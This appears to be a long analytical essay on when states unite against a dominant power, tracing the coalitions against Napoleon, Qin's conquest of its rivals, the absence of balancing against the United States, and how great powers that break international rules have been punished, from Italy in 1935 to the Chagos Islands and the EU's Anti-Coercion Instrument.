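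During the truce, the Russian, Prussian and Swedish rulers met at Trachenberg in Silesia to agree on a strategy. It came mainly from the Swedish crown prince, who had been one of Napoleon's marshals, and the Austrian chief of staff, Joseph Radetzky. The allies would form three armies, of roughly 95,000, 135,000 and 225,000 men. Any army that met Napoleon himself would retreat, while the others attacked his marshals and threatened his supply lines. The allies would fight Napoleon only when all three armies could attack him together.

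The plan countered two of Napoleon's advantages. His troops fought much better under his own command than under his subordinates, but he could be in only one place at a time. He had also won many campaigns by defeating his enemies separately, which he could not do to an army that refused to fight.

Fighting in late August tested the plan against both Napoleon and his subordinates. The largest allied army, from Bohemia, attacked Dresden, and Napoleon marched about 90 miles in 72 hours to defend the city. With at most 135,000 men he defeated over 200,000, inflicting about 38,000 casualties and losing 10,000. But within a week of that battle his subordinates lost at Grossbeeren, on the Katzbach and at Kulm, and on 6 September Marshal Ney lost at Dennewitz. When Napoleon marched against the army in Silesia, it withdrew, and he had to turn back because the army from Bohemia was advancing again.

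The three coalition armies closed in on Napoleon at Leipzig in October. On the 16th, the first day of the battle, he had about 177,000 men against their 257,000. By the 18th he had 195,000 and the coalition had 365,000. The Saxons in his army changed sides during the fighting. He retreated across the Rhine with about half the force he had brought to Leipzig, and most of his German allies had left him by the end of the year.

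Schneid attributes the Sixth Coalition's success above all to its unity of purpose, since the members put off their territorial disputes until they had beaten Napoleon. They also mixed their troops, with Russians serving in all three armies, alongside Austrians in one and Prussians in the others. A ruler who wanted to leave the war could not simply march his own army away, as the Russians had done in 1799. The coalition was also far luckier than its predecessors, because Napoleon had just lost several hundred thousand men without its help, so it is hard to say whether the same organisation would have beaten him in 1805.

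### The ban on separate peace

Once the allies were winning, they were again in danger of splitting. In November 1813 the Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, was willing to let France keep the Rhine and the Alps as its borders. Napoleon hesitated, and by the time he showed interest, the allies wanted to take Belgium from him as well. In February 1814 he won several battles against them inside France while their diplomats were negotiating with his at Châtillon.

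In the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March 1814, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to negotiate or make peace with France except "with common consent". Britain also agreed to pay the other three £5 million that year, divided equally. That was more than half of what it had spent on subsidies from 1793 to 1802. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, prints the treaty's text.

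The alliance was to last 20 years. If France attacked one member after the war, each of the others would send 60,000 men within two months. Britain could send money instead, at £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, or £1.3 million a year for its full share. The treaty also allowed each power to post officers with the others' armies to report home, which made it harder for a member to hold back unnoticed.

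The Treaty of Chaumont set no penalty for making a separate peace, and a similar ban in 1701 had failed. But this time a defector would have lost about £1.7 million in subsidies for the year, and the coalition was already close to winning. Napoleon abdicated within six weeks, so the ban was never tested for long.

The coalition's unity faded once France was no longer dangerous. In January 1815, Russia was claiming most of Poland and Prussia was claiming Saxony, so Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive alliance with France against them. Napoleon's return from exile in March reunited the four powers. After his defeat at Waterloo in June, they made France pay 700 million francs and support an occupying army of 150,000 men for up to five years, neither of which the peace of 1814 had required.

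### Did Europe balance against Napoleon?

Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that Europe did not balance against Napoleon until 1813. They consider him as great a threat to the international system as the Soviet Union was during the Cold War, when states did balance. Their history draws on Paul Schroeder, who argued in 1994 that states facing Napoleon often hid from the conflict or joined him.

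According to Whiteneck, Rosecrance and Lo find that Napoleon's opponents had a decisive advantage in resources and that military conditions favoured defence, so resisting him should have been easy. Rosecrance and Lo attribute the opponents' failure to a coordination problem that Napoleon made worse. He offered rewards to states that stayed out of coalitions, and his victories made his threats against the others more believable with each war.

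Whiteneck replies that states which gave in under attack were not choosing Napoleon's side. He lists ten times a state left a British-led coalition, and attributes seven of these departures to defeat, losses or occupation. He also starts his account in 1792 and emphasises that Britain organised coalitions throughout. In his version of the game between Austria and France, France does better by threatening Austria whatever Austria does. Austria's best response is to stay out if it has no British help, but to fight if Britain provides money, ships and troops.

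Austria's record supports Whiteneck. It went to war with France in 1792, 1799, 1805, 1809 and 1813, and it made peace in the first four wars only after serious defeats. Schneid adds that the Austrian chancellor never intended the peace of 1797 to last. A state that goes to war with France five times is not bandwagoning in any useful sense, even if it sends troops to help France in between.

Prussia's record fits Rosecrance and Lo better. Whiteneck says Prussia first left the coalition in 1793, after losses in the Rhineland, but Prussia made peace in 1795, when it was also worried about Poland. It then stayed neutral for over ten years and took Hanover before suffering another defeat by France. Bavaria joined Napoleon before Austerlitz and profited from the victory. Whiteneck says such states had no real choice, while Schneid thinks their agreements with France rested on mutual interests,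 although France dominated them.

British leadership does not explain the pattern well either. By Whiteneck's own account, Britain had armies on the continent in 1793–98 and from 1808. But the Second and Third Coalitions formed in the years between, and no great power joined Britain in 1810 or 1811, when it was fighting in Portugal and Spain. Whiteneck also assumes the payoffs in his game, so it shows only how British help could have changed Austria's choice.

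The defeats that Whiteneck cites result partly from the failure that Rosecrance and Lo describe. Napoleon beat Austria in 1805 while Prussia hesitated, so Austria was out of the war when France crushed Prussia in 1806. Whiteneck is right that many states wanted to resist, but they seldom resisted at the same time, and Rosecrance and Lo have the stronger case on that point.

### Was France ever stronger than all its opponents?

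The figures suggest that France by itself never held more than half of Europe's military strength, though it sometimes had more soldiers than the states fighting it.

| Date | France | Opponents in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch War, 1672–78 | 253,000 | 267,000 |
| Nine Years' War, 1688–97 | 362,000 | 406,000 |
| 1705 | 400,000 | 187,000 English and Dutch, plus Austria, the German states, Portugal and Savoy |
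| End of 1793 | 750,000 | 692,000 Austrians and Prussians at full strength, plus Britain, Spain, the Dutch and others |
| August 1813 | 443,000, with allies | 512,000 |

In 1705 France may well have outnumbered its active enemies. The Empire's armies had averaged about 127,000 men in the previous war, and if they were still that size, the main allies had about 314,000 men against 400,000 French. Sweden and Russia had another 270,000 between them but were fighting each other. A coalition that included them would have had 584,000 men, against 450,000 for France and Spain together. France was like the agent with 40 units, which a full coalition could beat but a partial one might not.

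At the end of 1793 France's army was larger than the full strength of Austria and Prussia combined, but Britain, Spain and the Dutch needed to add only 58,000 men for the coalition to outnumber it. By 1799 France had 400,000 men, fewer than Austria alone could field in theory. It still won the war, so its advantage must have come from organisation, leadership and its enemies' divisions as much as from numbers. Paper strengths also include garrisons and men who never reached the front, and they don't measure the quality of troops.

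France was also outnumbered. Around 1800 it had about 28 million people, while Russia, Austria, Britain and Prussia together had about 90 million. Salavrakos, in *An Analysis of the French economic industrial and military mobilization*, counts seven coalitions against France between 1789 and 1815 and says France defeated six before its enemies' combined resources overwhelmed it. He attributes its long success partly to ruthless exploitation of occupied territories.

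The years from 1807 to 1812 are the hardest to judge because Napoleon may have come close to holding half of Europe's resources. Annexations had raised the French Empire's population to about 44 million, and client states in Germany, Italy and Poland added tens of millions more. With Austria and Prussia as reluctant allies, he could draw on most of the continent outside Russia. But Russia alone had about 904,000 men in its land forces in September 1812, according to EPFL's *Napoleonic Wars*, and Britain still controlled the sea.

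Much of what Napoleon had gained could turn against him, whereas captured units in the Niou–Ordeshook model add permanently to the winner's strength. Austria and Prussia marched into Russia with him in 1812 but were both fighting him by August 1813. That October, the Bavarians used about 40,000 men to try to block his retreat from Leipzig.

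## How often states have united against the strongest power

France faced seven coalitions between 1789 and 1815, but one country's wars cannot show how states usually respond to the strongest power. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson looked for a pattern across five centuries of great-power politics, and other scholars have since studied much older state systems.

### Land powers and sea powers

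Levy and Thompson's first study (2005) covered Europe. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises its finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony, but not against leading land powers that fell short of that. Being the strongest state in Europe was therefore not enough to provoke a coalition. But states also did not wait until one state held most of Europe's military strength, since France provoked several coalitions without ever holding more than half of it by itself.

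It is hard to tell why the weaker leaders met no coalition. Their neighbours may not have feared them. But Levy has also argued that states with expansionist ambitions either lose to a blocking coalition or hold back because they expect one. A leader deterred in this way would look the same in the historical record as one its neighbours did not fear.

The second study, Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), found a different pattern at sea. It compared the concentration of naval and economic power with the alliances great powers formed for and against the leading sea power. When sea power was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leader more often than against it, and in larger groups.

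According to an extract from the article reprinted in *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a large army can cross a frontier, occupy territory and depose a government. Sea powers have smaller armies and mostly want access to markets, so they pose less danger to the homelands of other great powers. A continental state may welcome the leading sea power as an ally against a neighbour, as Austria welcomed British money against Napoleon. In 1915 the writer Norman Angell used the same reasoning to explain why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism".

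Distance may explain the lack of fear of leading sea powers better than the type of weapon does, since these powers have tended to be islands or far away. A state can also respond to a dominant navy without signing an alliance, by building ships or fortifying its coast. Levy and Thompson's theory recognises arms build-ups as a response to dominant land powers, but their results at sea concern alliances. Those results show that states seldom combined against the leading sea power, but don't rule out that states responded in other ways.

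Sea powers can also do great harm without invading. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) estimates that coastal areas create about two thirds of the world's wealth. Levy and Thompson say that resentment over markets is slight compared with the fear of invasion. That was surely true of Napoleon's neighbours, but it may be less true of rich countries that depend on trade and don't expect to be invaded.

### Eight older systems

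Levy and Thompson limit balance-of-power theory to Europe and perhaps some other continental systems. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues tested the theory in eight systems covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward balance (*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, 2007). Their cases include the Assyrian Empire and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

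The introduction to a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), defines balance and balancing. A system is balanced if it has two or more leading powers, and hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. A state is balancing only if it acts to check a potential hegemon, whether by making alliances, building up its own strength or copying the leader's methods. A state that sides with the potential hegemon against a local rival is bandwagoning, even if it fears the rival more.

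These definitions favour the theory in one respect, because they count failed attempts at balancing as support for it. Even so, the editors report that hegemony was repeatedly the outcome. They suggest several reasons. States left balancing to others or joined the winner for a share of the spoils. Often more than one state was a plausible threat, and weakening one helped another. Some empires learned to govern conquered land well enough to draw soldiers and taxes from it, so each conquest made the next easier, as in the Niou–Ordeshook model.

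Balances of power lasted longer where new powers could enter from outside, which is impossible once no outsiders are left. Russia and the United States both entered the European balance this way, joining against whichever state threatened to dominate the centre.

We cannot reliably estimate how often balancing fails from these eight systems, because they are few and not a random sample of history. But they do disprove the claim that balancing always succeeds. Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) and concluded that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, though a weak version might be consistent with it.

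### How Qin conquered its six rivals

The clearest failure on land was in China. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) describes more than three centuries, from 656 BC, in which one state after another tried to dominate the others and failed. Then Qin, a western state that had been weaker than the other great powers, conquered all six of its rivals (Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao) by 221 BC.

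From 356 BC, Qin replaced nobles with appointed officials, conscripted all its men, and gave land to registered men, whom it then taxed heavily. Before these reforms, it had started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterward, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

Other states allied against Qin only eight times in response to those 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it, but not decisively. Meanwhile, its six rivals fought 27 wars among themselves. Hui thinks this figure is too low because it leaves out wars between states that had already lost their great-power status. Qin often attacked a rival that was already fighting another.

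Qi was the leading power from 341 BC, and Qin did not catch up with it until 288, so for a long time Qin was not clearly the state to fear. Four years later an alliance formed against Qi, then a would-be hegemon, and crushed it. Balancing had worked as the theory predicts, but it had also removed the one state that could still match Qin. By the time Qin was unmistakably the main threat, it had badly weakened most of the other states.

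Qin also used bribes and deception to break up coalitions against it. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, the two strongest states of the time. Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to leave (a *li* is about 0.3 miles, though historians disagree about whether the figure meant length or area). Chu left the alliance, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu attacked twice without proper planning and lost 600 *li* of territory, and Qi did not help him. Under the models of bribery, breaking such a promise should make the next bribe more expensive, but Qin kept finding states willing to accept its offers.

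Zhao was the last rival with a strong army. In 279 BC, Qin was planning to invade Chu and asked Zhao for peace to avoid fighting on two fronts. Zhao agreed, and Chu lost the western half of its territory. Qin attacked Zhao in 262 and failed to beat it for two years. It then bribed officials at the Zhao court to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed, and won. After its victories, Qin killed huge numbers of enemy soldiers so that the losers could not recover.

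By 257 BC Qin held about half of the system's territory, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it. Under the Niou–Ordeshook model, they could no longer have resisted Qin. Yet in 247 BC an alliance defeated Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River. It was the only alliance against Qin that fought under a single commander, a general from Wei. Qin then bribed Wei officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

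No effective coalition formed again. In 236 BC, Qin switched from taking land piecemeal to swift conquest because its strategist Li Si feared that a slow advance might let the other states recover and unite. Qin conquered Han in 230 and Qi, the last of these states, in 221.

Qin's defeat in 247 BC suggests that the majority threshold is less sharp in practice than in the model, because a well-led coalition beat a state with about half the territory. But the coalition had to stay together long enough to undo decades of conquest, and Qin could stop it by deceiving a single king.

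Hui also suggests that Europe survived as a system of many states partly because, for much of the period, its strongest states were too badly organised to conquer it. The early would-be conquerors, France and the Habsburgs, hired mercenaries they could not afford, borrowed on ruinous terms and sold public offices, and they could seldom keep what they took. Coalitions may therefore deserve only part of the credit for stopping them.

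### Why no coalition formed against the United States

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without an equal. Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted that other great powers would soon rise to oppose it. Layne later admitted in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that they were wrong. Other major powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as to balance against it. The likeliest opponents, Russia, China, Germany and Japan, all had serious problems at home. It is also harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising.

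In 1999, William Wohlforth argued that once power is concentrated enough in the strongest state, opposing that state becomes "prohibitively costly". He and Stephen Brooks developed the idea in *World Out of Balance* (2008). According to a 2015 review of the book on Oliver Stuenkel's website, they held that the United States had a greater concentration of power than any state in three centuries, and that military and diplomatic balancing had become too costly to constrain it.

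This threshold differs from holding half of all resources. Justin Tepper puts the American economy at roughly 26% of world output in 1990. Countries with just over a third of the remaining output could have matched it, and all the others together had nearly three times as much. By this measure the United States was closer to the agent with 40 units than to the one with 70. However, the American lead in military power was larger, and much of the remaining output belonged to American allies. Brooks and Wohlforth's argument is therefore that a coalition would have been hard to assemble and expensive to arm, not that other states had too few resources to form one.

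The argument is hard to test unless someone specifies the threshold in advance. Otherwise, the only evidence that a state has passed it is the absence of a coalition, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

Other scholars replied that states were already using diplomacy, international institutions and limited cooperation to constrain the strongest state without a formal alliance. They called this soft balancing, and their leading example was the opposition of France, Germany and Russia to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

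In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) counted an action as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They examined Iraq, Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India, and military coordination within the EU. In each case they compared balancing with four simpler motives: profit, regional security, disagreement over a policy, and domestic politics. They found no evidence that American power itself had influenced the other major powers. They also pointed out that allies had obstructed the United States during the Cold War, when France left NATO's military command and the Europeans refused to help in Vietnam.

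The test suits the theory of the balance of power, but norm enforcement needs a different one. A coalition that enforces a norm opposes an agent for what it does, so its resistance would take the form of disputes over policy. The opponents of the Iraq war did not prevent the invasion and may not have been balancing, but they may still have been trying to penalize an act they thought wrong.

Layne thinks balancing was delayed rather than absent. A state can close the economic gap first and build up its military later, which he believed China was doing. American allies can also engage in what he calls leash-slipping, building up their own forces to gain independence from Washington even if they don't expect an American attack.

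The 2015 *Book review* argues that events had made Brooks and Wohlforth's view out of date. It cites Russia's annexation of Crimea, the refusal of Brazil, India, China and South Africa to help isolate Russia, and China's construction of islands in the South China Sea. These actions defied the United States, but Russia and China also had local reasons for them, and taking a neighbour's territory is not an obvious way to restrain a hegemon. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that wants a more restrained American foreign policy, says that America's pursuit of primacy is uniting its adversaries. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, which measures power mainly by land forces, treats the present system as having three great powers, which would mean there is no longer a hegemon to unite against.

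Events in 2025 and 2026 further challenged the idea that nothing constrains the United States. China's controls on rare earths won a pause in American restrictions, and eight European countries sent soldiers to Greenland. But China acted alone, and the eight remained in NATO with the country they were resisting. France's offer of nuclear cooperation to its neighbours looks more like leash-slipping than an alliance against Washington. It may also reflect fear that the United States will fail to protect its allies. Brooks and Wohlforth note that in 2001 John Mearsheimer attributed the growing independence of American allies to their worry that the United States would prove unreliable in a crisis, which was de Gaulle's worry too.

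### Not feared, or too strong to oppose

Defenders of American primacy have often explained the absence of a coalition against the United States by arguing both that other states could not balance against it and that they did not need to. If states stay out because they do not fear the leader, it has a reason to behave well, since a coalition may form as soon as its conduct changes. But the leader can behave as it likes if other states stay out because they could not win, or could win only with ruinous losses.

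Levy and Thompson's findings on sea powers favour the first explanation. More states allied with the leading sea power as it grew. States that merely felt too weak to resist would have had little reason to do this unless they were afraid, and Levy and Thompson think most wanted its help or a share of its gains. Wohlforth's threshold is a version of the second explanation.

Before 284 BC, Qin's rivals could have beaten it but were more afraid of Qi and of one another. Between 284 and 257 they recognised the danger from Qin and had the strength to meet it, but they spent part of that time making separate bargains with Qin. After 257 they still recognised the danger but were too weak to meet it. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived during the last decades of the rivalry, thought that states which kept rescuing their weak neighbours would only exhaust themselves.

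A change in American conduct should help to tell the explanations apart, because it alters how much other states fear the United States without altering its strength. After the American threats over Greenland, several allies that had shown no sign of balancing moved soldiers and discussed trade retaliation. This suggests that they had been passive at least partly because they did not fear the United States. But their response was small, and they still depended on American gas and military protection, so the risk of losing these probably held them back as well.

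## What happens when great powers break international rules

No general law forbade the conquests of Qin or Napoleon. Since 1945 the United Nations Charter has banned the threat or use of force against any state's territory, so a coalition that resists a conqueror can now claim to be enforcing a rule as well as protecting itself. But the Charter also lets any of five countries veto Security Council action to enforce the ban.

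### The Security Council veto

The UN Charter gives the power to punish aggressors to the Security Council, which has 15 members. The Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. Either decision needs nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. A Council member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it can vote on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself or an ally.

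The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but a permanent member can veto that too. The other states cannot abolish the veto, because all five permanent members must ratify any change to the Charter.

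When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 11 members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution deploring the attack, and Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto, then demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5. But the Assembly can only recommend sanctions, not order them.

Abolishing the veto would change less than it might seem. Without it, the Security Council could have ordered sanctions on Russia, but military enforcement would still have required an army willing to fight a nuclear power. The veto matters more for states that have not taken sides. India, for example, recognises only UN-approved sanctions, so without them it had no duty to stop buying Russian oil.

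### Five violations compared

The five cases below differ in how strong the violator was and in what other states could do about it.

| Violator and rule | Who could have punished it | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935: ban on aggressive war | Britain, France and some 50 other states | Trade sanctions that left out oil | Italy conquered Ethiopia |
| United States, 1980s: bans on force and intervention in Nicaragua | The Security Council, the US Congress | The US vetoed enforcement, and Congress cut off military aid to the rebels for a time | The US paid no reparations |
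| China, 2016 award: law of the sea | Its neighbours and the United States | Protests and naval patrols | China kept its bases, and the Philippines moved closer to the United States |
| Russia, 2022: ban on conquest | The United States, the EU and their allies | Broad sanctions, weapons for Ukraine | Russia lost money and markets but kept most of the land |
| Britain, Chagos Islands: duty to complete decolonisation | UN members, through votes and courts | An advisory opinion and a General Assembly vote | Britain agreed to hand over the islands but has not done so |

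When Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, both countries belonged to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Under the League's Covenant, a member that went to war illegally was treated as having attacked all the others, and they were supposed to cut off trade with it at once. About 50 states agreed to sanctions. From November they stopped arms sales and loans to Italy, refused Italian goods and withheld materials such as rubber and tin. But they kept selling it oil, coal and steel, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

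Britain and France could have defeated Italy, but they held back because they hoped for Italian help against Germany, and because the British navy feared losing ships it might need against Japan. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia, and gave up the plan only after the press revealed it.

League experts estimated in February 1936 that an oil embargo would take about three and a half months to work if exporters in the United States, which was not a League member, did not fill the gap. An embargo that began with the other sanctions might therefore have taken effect by early March, two months before Italy captured Addis Ababa, but one begun in February would have been too late. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini said in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced him to withdraw within a week. Italy was never stronger than the coalition,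 but the coalition's leading members cared more about other enemies.

### Defying a court

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing government. The United States stopped taking part after the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, and later withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction. In June 1986 the Court found that the United States had used force illegally and owed reparations. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance. That October, 11 members voted in favour, three abstained and the United States vetoed the resolution. The United States never paid, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

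President Reagan faced more effective opposition at home. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 in April 1984, and Congress banned military aid to the contras later that year. But both votes came well before the judgment. The House of Representatives approved $100 million in new aid two days before the Court ruled, and Congress gave final approval afterward. American politicians objected to the conduct that the Court condemned, but the ruling seems to have influenced them very little.

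China also refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case against it under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea, and that it had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. The ruling was binding, but China declared it null and void, and the convention has no body that can enforce it.

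The Philippines then stopped pressing its case. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president less than two weeks before the award, set it aside in the hope of better relations and Chinese investment. Gregory Poling, a specialist on the dispute, judged in *Failing or Incomplete?* (2019) that China was complying with only two of the award's 11 parts.

China did lose some cooperation later. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., revived the award and in 2023 gave American forces access to four more Philippine bases. It is hard to say how much the award contributed, because Chinese ships were also harassing Philippine ones, which would have alarmed any government in Manila.

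### Sanctions on a nuclear power

The countries that imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022 together had more than 20 times its economic output. They froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from international payments and restricted exports of technology. They could damage Russia's economy and arm Ukraine, but they could not use their full strength because a direct war with Russia could have become a nuclear one. NATO governments therefore refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone.

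Russia's output fell by a little over 1% in 2022 and then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, helped by military spending and oil sales to China and India. At the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine. But the invasion also harmed Russia's interests. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, and Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from 45% in 2021 to 19% in 2024. These losses did not make Russia withdraw, though they may make another government more cautious about attacking a neighbour.

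### Britain and the Chagos Islands

Britain agreed to surrender the Chagos Islands, an archipelago in the Indian Ocean, although nobody had threatened it with force or sanctions. According to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026), Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then evicted as many as 2,000 people so that the United States could build a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia.

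In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius and should end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. The UN General Assembly then gave Britain six months to leave, by 116 votes to 6. Neither decision was binding, and Britain did not leave by the deadline. But it opened talks with Mauritius in 2022, and in May 2025 it signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty. Under the treaty, Britain would lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, paying at least £120 million a year.

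The British government of the time argued it had to secure the base because international courts might rule its claim to the islands unlawful, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands*. If that was the real reason, an opinion that nobody could enforce had still made it riskier for Britain to do nothing. The treaty also let Britain and the United States keep the base, which they valued most, so they would have had to give up much less by complying than by closing it.

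The United States had welcomed the treaty but then turned against it. In January 2026, during the Greenland dispute, Trump called the transfer an act of "great stupidity". The bill to ratify the treaty ran out of time in Parliament, and in September the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that Britain "can't go ahead without American support". *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) attributes the American reversal to tensions over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let the United States use the island for offensive operations against Iran. It argues that Mauritius gave up its leverage by accepting the base. But Britain would probably not have signed a treaty that put the base at risk.

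The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reported on 6 November that the treaty was still unratified. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just said that he wanted to "recast the arrangement", and he suggested the American agreement with Denmark over Greenland as a possible model. He and the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work out a shared plan by the end of the year. Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reports that Mauritius insists on taking part in any talks about the base, with its sovereignty as their starting point. Britain still administers the islands seven years after the General Assembly's deadline.

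### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU can retaliate under its Anti-Coercion Instrument without the Security Council's approval. The instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), defines coercion as a foreign government applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to change a decision by the EU or one of its members. Trump's tariff threat over Greenland met this definition, but an American landing on the island would not have.

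The European Commission first examines the case, normally for no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the member governments in the Council to confirm the finding, normally within ten weeks. Confirmation takes a qualified majority, which is 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission then asks the foreign government to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to judge whether countermeasures are needed. If the talks fail, the Commission can adopt countermeasures with the approval of a committee of member governments. These usually apply within three months. If every stage took its full normal time, the response would come after about 15 months, though the EU can act faster.

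The law permits ten kinds of response. The EU can raise tariffs, restrict imports and exports, and exclude foreign firms from public contracts. It can also limit services, investment and banking, or suspend the protection of patents and other intellectual property. The Commission may coordinate its response with other countries under similar pressure. In the Greenland dispute, these could have included Britain and Norway.

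Under the law, any EU response must be proportionate and not exceed the injury to the EU. That limit would make the law a weak deterrent against a state that could take what it wanted. The limit matters less against a state that relies on threats, because if the target refuses and the state then imposes tariffs, it suffers retaliation without getting what it demanded.

By November 2026 the EU had never used the instrument. According to Euronews (2026), its governments did not seriously consider doing so in 2025, when the United States tripled its tariffs on European goods. They came closer during the dispute over Greenland, when EU ambassadors held an emergency meeting on 18 January 2026. One diplomat told Euronews that this time there would be a qualified majority for using the instrument. TRT World's *US warns EU against tariff ‘bazooka’ over Greenland row* (2026) reports that President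 Macron urged the EU to use it, while the American trade envoy, Jamieson Greer, warned that this would "not be wise".

Trump dropped the tariffs three days after the ambassadors met. If the Commission had opened its examination on the day of the meeting, and both it and the Council had taken their full normal time, the finding of coercion would have come in late July, eight weeks after the tariffs were due to reach 25%.

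The EU has not used the law against China either. In October 2026 it instead negotiated a cap on imports of Chinese hybrid cars and more predictable licences for rare earths. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and lacks only the political will to use it.

Data from the Global Trade Policy Observatory help explain why that will is often missing. Of 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016, none directly hit or particularly exposed more than seven members, and 12 members do not appear in the data. At least eight governments would therefore have had to risk retaliation for the sake of others. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) interprets the threat against six EU members over Greenland as an attempt to divide the EU. The Commission plans to propose a solidarity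 mechanism in December 2026 for members facing such pressure. Like Britain's subsidies to its allies against Napoleon, it could make it easier for the states most exposed to retaliation to resist.

### Do the rules bind only the weak?

Shortly before the South China Sea award, the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling when it believed the ruling infringed its sovereignty or security. This claim is hard to disprove, because a government that accepts a ruling can always say no vital interest was at stake. Russia was nearly an exception. In 2013 it arrested the crew of a Greenpeace ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, and refused to take part in the Netherlands' case against it. But it released the crew and the ship, and in 2019 it paid €2.7 million to settle the matter.

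Great powers comply more readily on trade. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the tariffs in November 2003. The EU prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports, and President George W. Bush lifted them within a month of the ruling. However, the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the WTO's appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

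Louis Henkin made the best-known case for optimism in *How Nations Behave* (1968), arguing that states nearly always keep their obligations. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that much of this compliance may be easy, because states tend to sign treaties that require little of them. Suppose a great power faces 1,000 situations in which a rule applies. It wants to break the rule in 20 of them and does so in 15. It complies 98.5% of the time, but the rule restrained it in only five of those 20 cases.

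Statistical studies have tried to measure this restraint. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein (2005) found that most of this difference disappeared once she allowed for the conditions that had led governments to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that some effect remained when they compared similar countries. All three studies cover states in general, and there are too few great powers to repeat the test on them alone.

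Violators can also lose help they were counting on. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq through Turkey. Members voted 264 to 250 in favour of the motion, but abstentions left it three votes short of the required majority. The Turkish constitution allows foreign troops only where international law makes their presence legitimate, and the Security Council had not authorised the invasion. Most Turks opposed the war for other reasons too, so the law was only part of the explanation. The United States invaded from the south instead.

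The damage to a violator's reputation may not spread far. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has different reputations in different fields, so others may distrust its promises on one subject and still rely on them on another. States also seem to treat some violations as much worse than others. Anadolu reports that Burnham said he would not invite Vladimir Putin to the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester but hoped Xi Jinping would attend, although China still rejects the 2016 award.

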